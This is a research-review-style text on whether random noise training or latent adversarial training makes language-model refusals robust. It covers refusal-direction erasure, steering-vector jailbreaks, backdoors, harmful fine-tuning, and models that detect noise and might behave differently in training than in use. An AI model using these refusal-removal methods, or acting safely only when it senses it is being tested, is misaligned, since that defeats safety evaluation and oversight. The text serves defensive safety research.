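Weak tests can make one defence look better than another when it isn't. A false advantage of this kind should shrink as attacks get stronger or less like the perturbations used in training. Weak tests can also hide a real difference because every model scores near zero.

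### How much of a random vector points along the refusal direction

The overlap (cosine similarity) between a random vector with $d$ entries and any fixed direction averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 entries, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Half of all random vectors push the model towards refusing, and only about one in 1,500 has an overlap above 0.05 with the direction of complying.

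*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* measured how fast the attack success rate changed as each steering vector got stronger, then fitted a straight line relating that rate of change to the vector's overlap with the refusal direction. The attack told the model to begin its answer with a given sentence. Overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

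The fitted lines roughly predict the effect of random vectors of the same length. A random vector with a typical overlap would change the attack success rate by 0.6 percentage points per unit of steering strength in Llama-2-7B and by 2.7 points in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, with increases about as likely as decreases. This prediction extrapolates from vectors that represent behaviours, but it is consistent with the sensitive-directions explanation.

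However, overlap predicts the damage much better than it explains it. When the team removed the overlapping part from each steering vector, the vectors' average effect on attack success fell by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for other causes. They used an optimiser to find one direction that could be removed from a steering vector to restore refusals without losing the vector's intended effect or causing extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success rates.

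| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the usual refusal direction undid less than half of the damage, while removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it. A few directions seem to control much of the model's safety, but the one that researchers usually compute isn't always the most important. The comparison slightly overstates the learned direction's advantage, because the optimiser could also make the model refuse more than it did originally, as happened with both Qwen models.

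*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) compared removing refusal directions with removing random ones. Erasing one refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states raised the attack success rate from 1% to 65%. Erasing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models unchanged. Only the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, became easier to attack (22% to 45%). But erasing one random direction removes a component only about 1/64 as long as a 4,096-entry hidden state, so the test shows that refusal doesn't depend on a typical direction but doesn't show that large noise is harmless.

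Large noise breaks some refusals, and its overlap with the refusal direction is probably too small to explain this. Adding a random vector three quarters as long as the hidden state moves the state along the refusal direction by only about 1.2% of the state's length, yet such vectors broke 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. Korznikov and colleagues also found that combining 20 random vectors, each of which had worked on the same request, produced an attack that worked on many others. Combining vectors tends to cancel whatever they don't share, so the successful ones probably had a small component in common that matters for many requests. That would fit a model with more than one sensitive direction, but far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of its hidden state.

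### What LAT did to refusal in Llama-2-7B

Abbas and colleagues examined the internals of trained models. They expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would make it harder to remove, but LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions.

One study compared Llama-2-7B-chat, which had only its original safety tuning, with two further-trained copies. One copy trained under adversarial perturbations of its embeddings, and the other under perturbations of its fourth layer (LAT). For each model, the study computed the difference between the layer 14 hidden states in each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Singular value decomposition then showed how much of the variation in these differences lay along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

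Another attack erased a refusal direction from every layer of each model while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. The direction came either from the model itself or, in a transferred attack, from another model. The last three columns show the share of requests that each model still refused.

| Model | Variation along first direction | Variation along second direction | Own refusal direction erased | Chat model's direction erased | LAT model's direction erased |
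|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49% | 5% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| With LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated about three quarters of the variation in two directions. When all three models were tested against the same direction, the LAT model refused most often, but its lead over the model trained in embedding space was within sampling error. When each model was tested against its own direction, the LAT model was much weaker than the embedding-trained model (16.9% versus 38.1%). Abbas and colleagues also describe it as weaker than the original chat model in this test, but the 3.5-point difference could be due to chance. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most damaging to all three models.

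A possible reason comes from Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, who studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. He used the stable rank, which roughly counts how many directions a set of vectors occupies. For a matrix $M$ whose rows are the vectors, it is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values and $s_1$ is the largest. A higher stable rank went with refusals that were harder to remove by erasing one direction. If the shares reported by Abbas and colleagues refer to squared singular values, as is usual, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first share. This gives 2.3 for embedding-space training, 2.0 for the chat model and 1.9 for LAT, the same order as their refusal rates when they lost their own directions. Three models are too few to establish the link, but they agree with it.

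Labunets also showed that changing the training data alone can change the stable rank. When every refusal in the training set begins with the same word, training on that first word pushes the last layer's hidden states towards the word's output vector. The stable rank of the first-word targets equals 1 divided by the share of refusals with the most common opening, so it is 1 if every refusal begins with "I'm" and 10 if ten openings are equally common. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the resulting changes inside the model and weakened the erasure attack, without any perturbations in training.

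This makes the results of Abbas and colleagues harder to interpret. The original chat model received none of the further training, so its differences from the other two may come partly from the training data. The comparison between LAT and embedding-space training is more reliable because both used the same framework.

Neither comparison directly tests random noise, because the "noise" in the paper is LAT's optimised perturbations. The earlier curvature argument suggests that noise training concentrates sensitivity in a few directions and adversarial training spreads it out. LAT's concentrated refusal doesn't fit that prediction, but Abbas and colleagues measured how harmful and harmless requests differ inside the model, whereas the prediction concerns how the loss responds to perturbations.

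One speculative interpretation is that LAT gives the model a stronger refusal signal, which is harder to overcome but easier to find and erase. Testing this would require jailbreak prompts, which the study didn't use.

### Whether models can tell that they are under noise

Noise training could also teach a model to behave well only when noise is present. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) made this more plausible in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They gave eight open models a prompt with two sentences, added Gaussian noise to the model's internal activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence was perturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, all eight were right around 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Over a range of noise levels, the models could identify the perturbed sentence and still answer simple questions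 about the sentences with at least 95% accuracy.

In a harder test, the models saw one sentence and had to say whether it contained a perturbation. When it didn't, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise in the range, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. An OLMo model could already locate perturbations after pretraining, before any safety training.

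A noise-trained model might therefore learn to refuse harmful requests more readily only when its hidden states are noisy. It would do well in tests that add noise but be no more resistant to jailbreaks, which don't add noise. Fornasiere and colleagues raise a broader concern about dropout, which developers normally use only in training. A model that detects dropout could behave differently in training and in ordinary use.

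However, the experiments don't show that noise-trained models do this. The experiments used direct multiple-choice questions and included no training under noise or tests of refusals. A model can recognise noise and still resist it. Models might also recognise perturbations found by an optimiser, so the same concern could apply to adversarial training.

The defences tested so far give mixed evidence on whether robustness depends on detecting noise. Gu and colleagues' smallest Llama improved far more under noise than on other sets of harmful requests. A noise-dependent rule would produce this result, but so would overfitting to the training requests. Fan and colleagues added noise to the weights only during training, and the finished model still resisted relearning better than one trained without noise, so its robustness can't have depended on detecting noise during the test. Running a noise-trained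 model on the same jailbreaks with and without noise would show whether that model's robustness depends on noise.

### Accidental shifts

Smoothing is the best explanation when nobody chooses the disturbance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, first trained models for safety in the usual way, then took a small number of extra steps using randomly perturbed weights. For weights $\theta$, a Gaussian vector $v$ and a small scale $\beta$, each step follows

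$$\frac{L(\theta+\beta v)-L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Averaged over many draws of $v$, this is the gradient of the expected loss under weight noise. The method therefore has the same objective as random-noise training on the weights, but doesn't use backpropagation. Liu and colleagues report that the extra steps made safety more robust to weight noise, activation noise and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They concentrated the steps on the layers where noise and quantization weakened safety most.

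Ford and colleagues' results on image corruptions also fit the smoothing explanation. But smoothing can't explain the success of Dang and colleagues' repair of models unlearned with RMU, because the noise there leaves the average objective unchanged.

### Jailbreak prompts

The training data and a few sensitive directions together best explain the jailbreak results. Refusal examples alone produced most of the gain in jailbreak resistance in Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 experiment but none of it in Yu and colleagues', so the data can matter a lot but isn't always enough.

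*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* gives the clearest evidence that direction matters. Its 64 random starting directions produced harmful answers 17% of the time, and after two optimisation steps, directions of the same length did so 72% of the time. Random noise of this length would therefore give a model far fewer failures to learn from than optimised directions would.

The same paper compared targeted LAT with ReFAT, which needs no inner search. The grader scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100, and the table averages these scores over seven attacks.

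| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Many optimised directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

ReFAT and targeted LAT did about equally well. The team that compared them was promoting a third method, so it had no obvious reason to favour either. Their similar results support the earlier suggestion that having a good direction matters more than how the method finds it. The last column suggests that protecting several directions works better than protecting one.

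Damage to the model explains only some of the gain. Targeted LAT raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 10% to 38% on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, it raised them only from 1.2% to 4.7% while cutting the average harmfulness score by three quarters. General ability fell by at most about four points in any of the three models.

Weak training perturbations are a more serious concern. On Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT lowered the score for GCG from 49.9 to 6.9, but the score for CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as computer code, fell only from 23.3 to 19.9. Training with the optimised directions lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6.3, so the weakness was in targeted LAT's perturbations rather than in adversarial training itself.

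Plain fine-tuning can look safer than it is in the same way. *CLEAR* (2026) attacked fine-tuned Gemma models by optimising very small changes to their hidden states at three depths. The models had done well in standard safety tests, but the attacks succeeded 22% to 47% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 31% to 54% of the time when fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights. An attack like this could reveal differences between noise-trained and adversarially trained models that don't show up with ordinary prompts.

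Chance differences between training runs could also make the comparisons misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied twelve models that shared a data recipe but came from three pretraining runs, each with four random seeds for the later training. Erasing the refusal direction doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve, but different jailbreaks worked on different models. A defence's advantage on a few attacks in one training run may therefore be luck, and most published comparisons appear to use one run per method.

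These comparisons suggest that random noise would provide little of the added protection against jailbreaks that comes from searching for adversarial perturbations of the same size. This is an inference, because the main experiments on these defences did not include random noise as a comparison.

### Backdoors

No single explanation fits the backdoor results. In Min and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened some backdoors but strengthened others, so clean data alone doesn't explain the defence's effect. Smoothing has better support, since their penalty on abrupt changes between layers produced most of the defence's effect even without perturbations.

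The sensitive-directions explanation is also less convincing for backdoors. An untargeted search moves in the direction that raises the loss on clean examples fastest, but the trigger may push the hidden states in a different direction. If so, the search is hardly better aimed at the backdoor than random noise. This could explain why LAT's advantage over noise was so inconsistent for text in Casper and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could check by planting a backdoor, recording how its trigger shifts the hidden states, and measuring the overlap between that shift and LAT's perturbations. An overlap near 1/64 would mean that the search was no better aimed than noise.

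### Later fine-tuning

Several studies describe a "safety basin", a region of weight settings in which a model stays safe. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), random weight changes inside the basin leave safety intact, but safety collapses suddenly at the edge, and fine-tuning on harmful data moves the model past that edge. Models with a larger safety margin, averaged over 100 random directions, take more harmful data to break, so smoothing should give some protection.

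*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) turns robustness to weight noise into a guarantee. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 out of 1 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. By the formula used in randomized smoothing, moving the weights by a distance $D$ leaves a score under the same noise of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - D/0.003\big)$$

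This falls to 0.5 when $D$ reaches 0.0038. In full fine-tuning with Adam, a common optimiser, the first update moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7.6 billion weights, the total distance is about 0.87, more than 200 times as far. The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the noise the model can withstand, so covering that update would take noise more than 200 times stronger, which would almost certainly destroy the model. Most fine-tuning does far less harm than the worst case, so the model may stay safe well beyond 0.0038, but the guarantee no longer applies there.

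An attacker's training keeps moving the weights in directions that undo safety, which random noise rarely does. This fits Fan and colleagues' results, in which the gap between noise and the more effective worst-case method was largest against longer attacks. Their models had the same unlearning data and similar general ability, so neither the data nor damage to the model explains the gap. Damage better explains the Vaccine experiment, where noise clearly reduced harmful answers only when it also ruined the model.

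Protecting a few directions may not be enough either. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two lines of work that identified the weights most responsible for safety and froze them during fine-tuning, but the models in both could still become unsafe. Fine-tuning can apparently get around the frozen weights by changing others, so a defence that covers only the directions found by a short search could fail in the same way.
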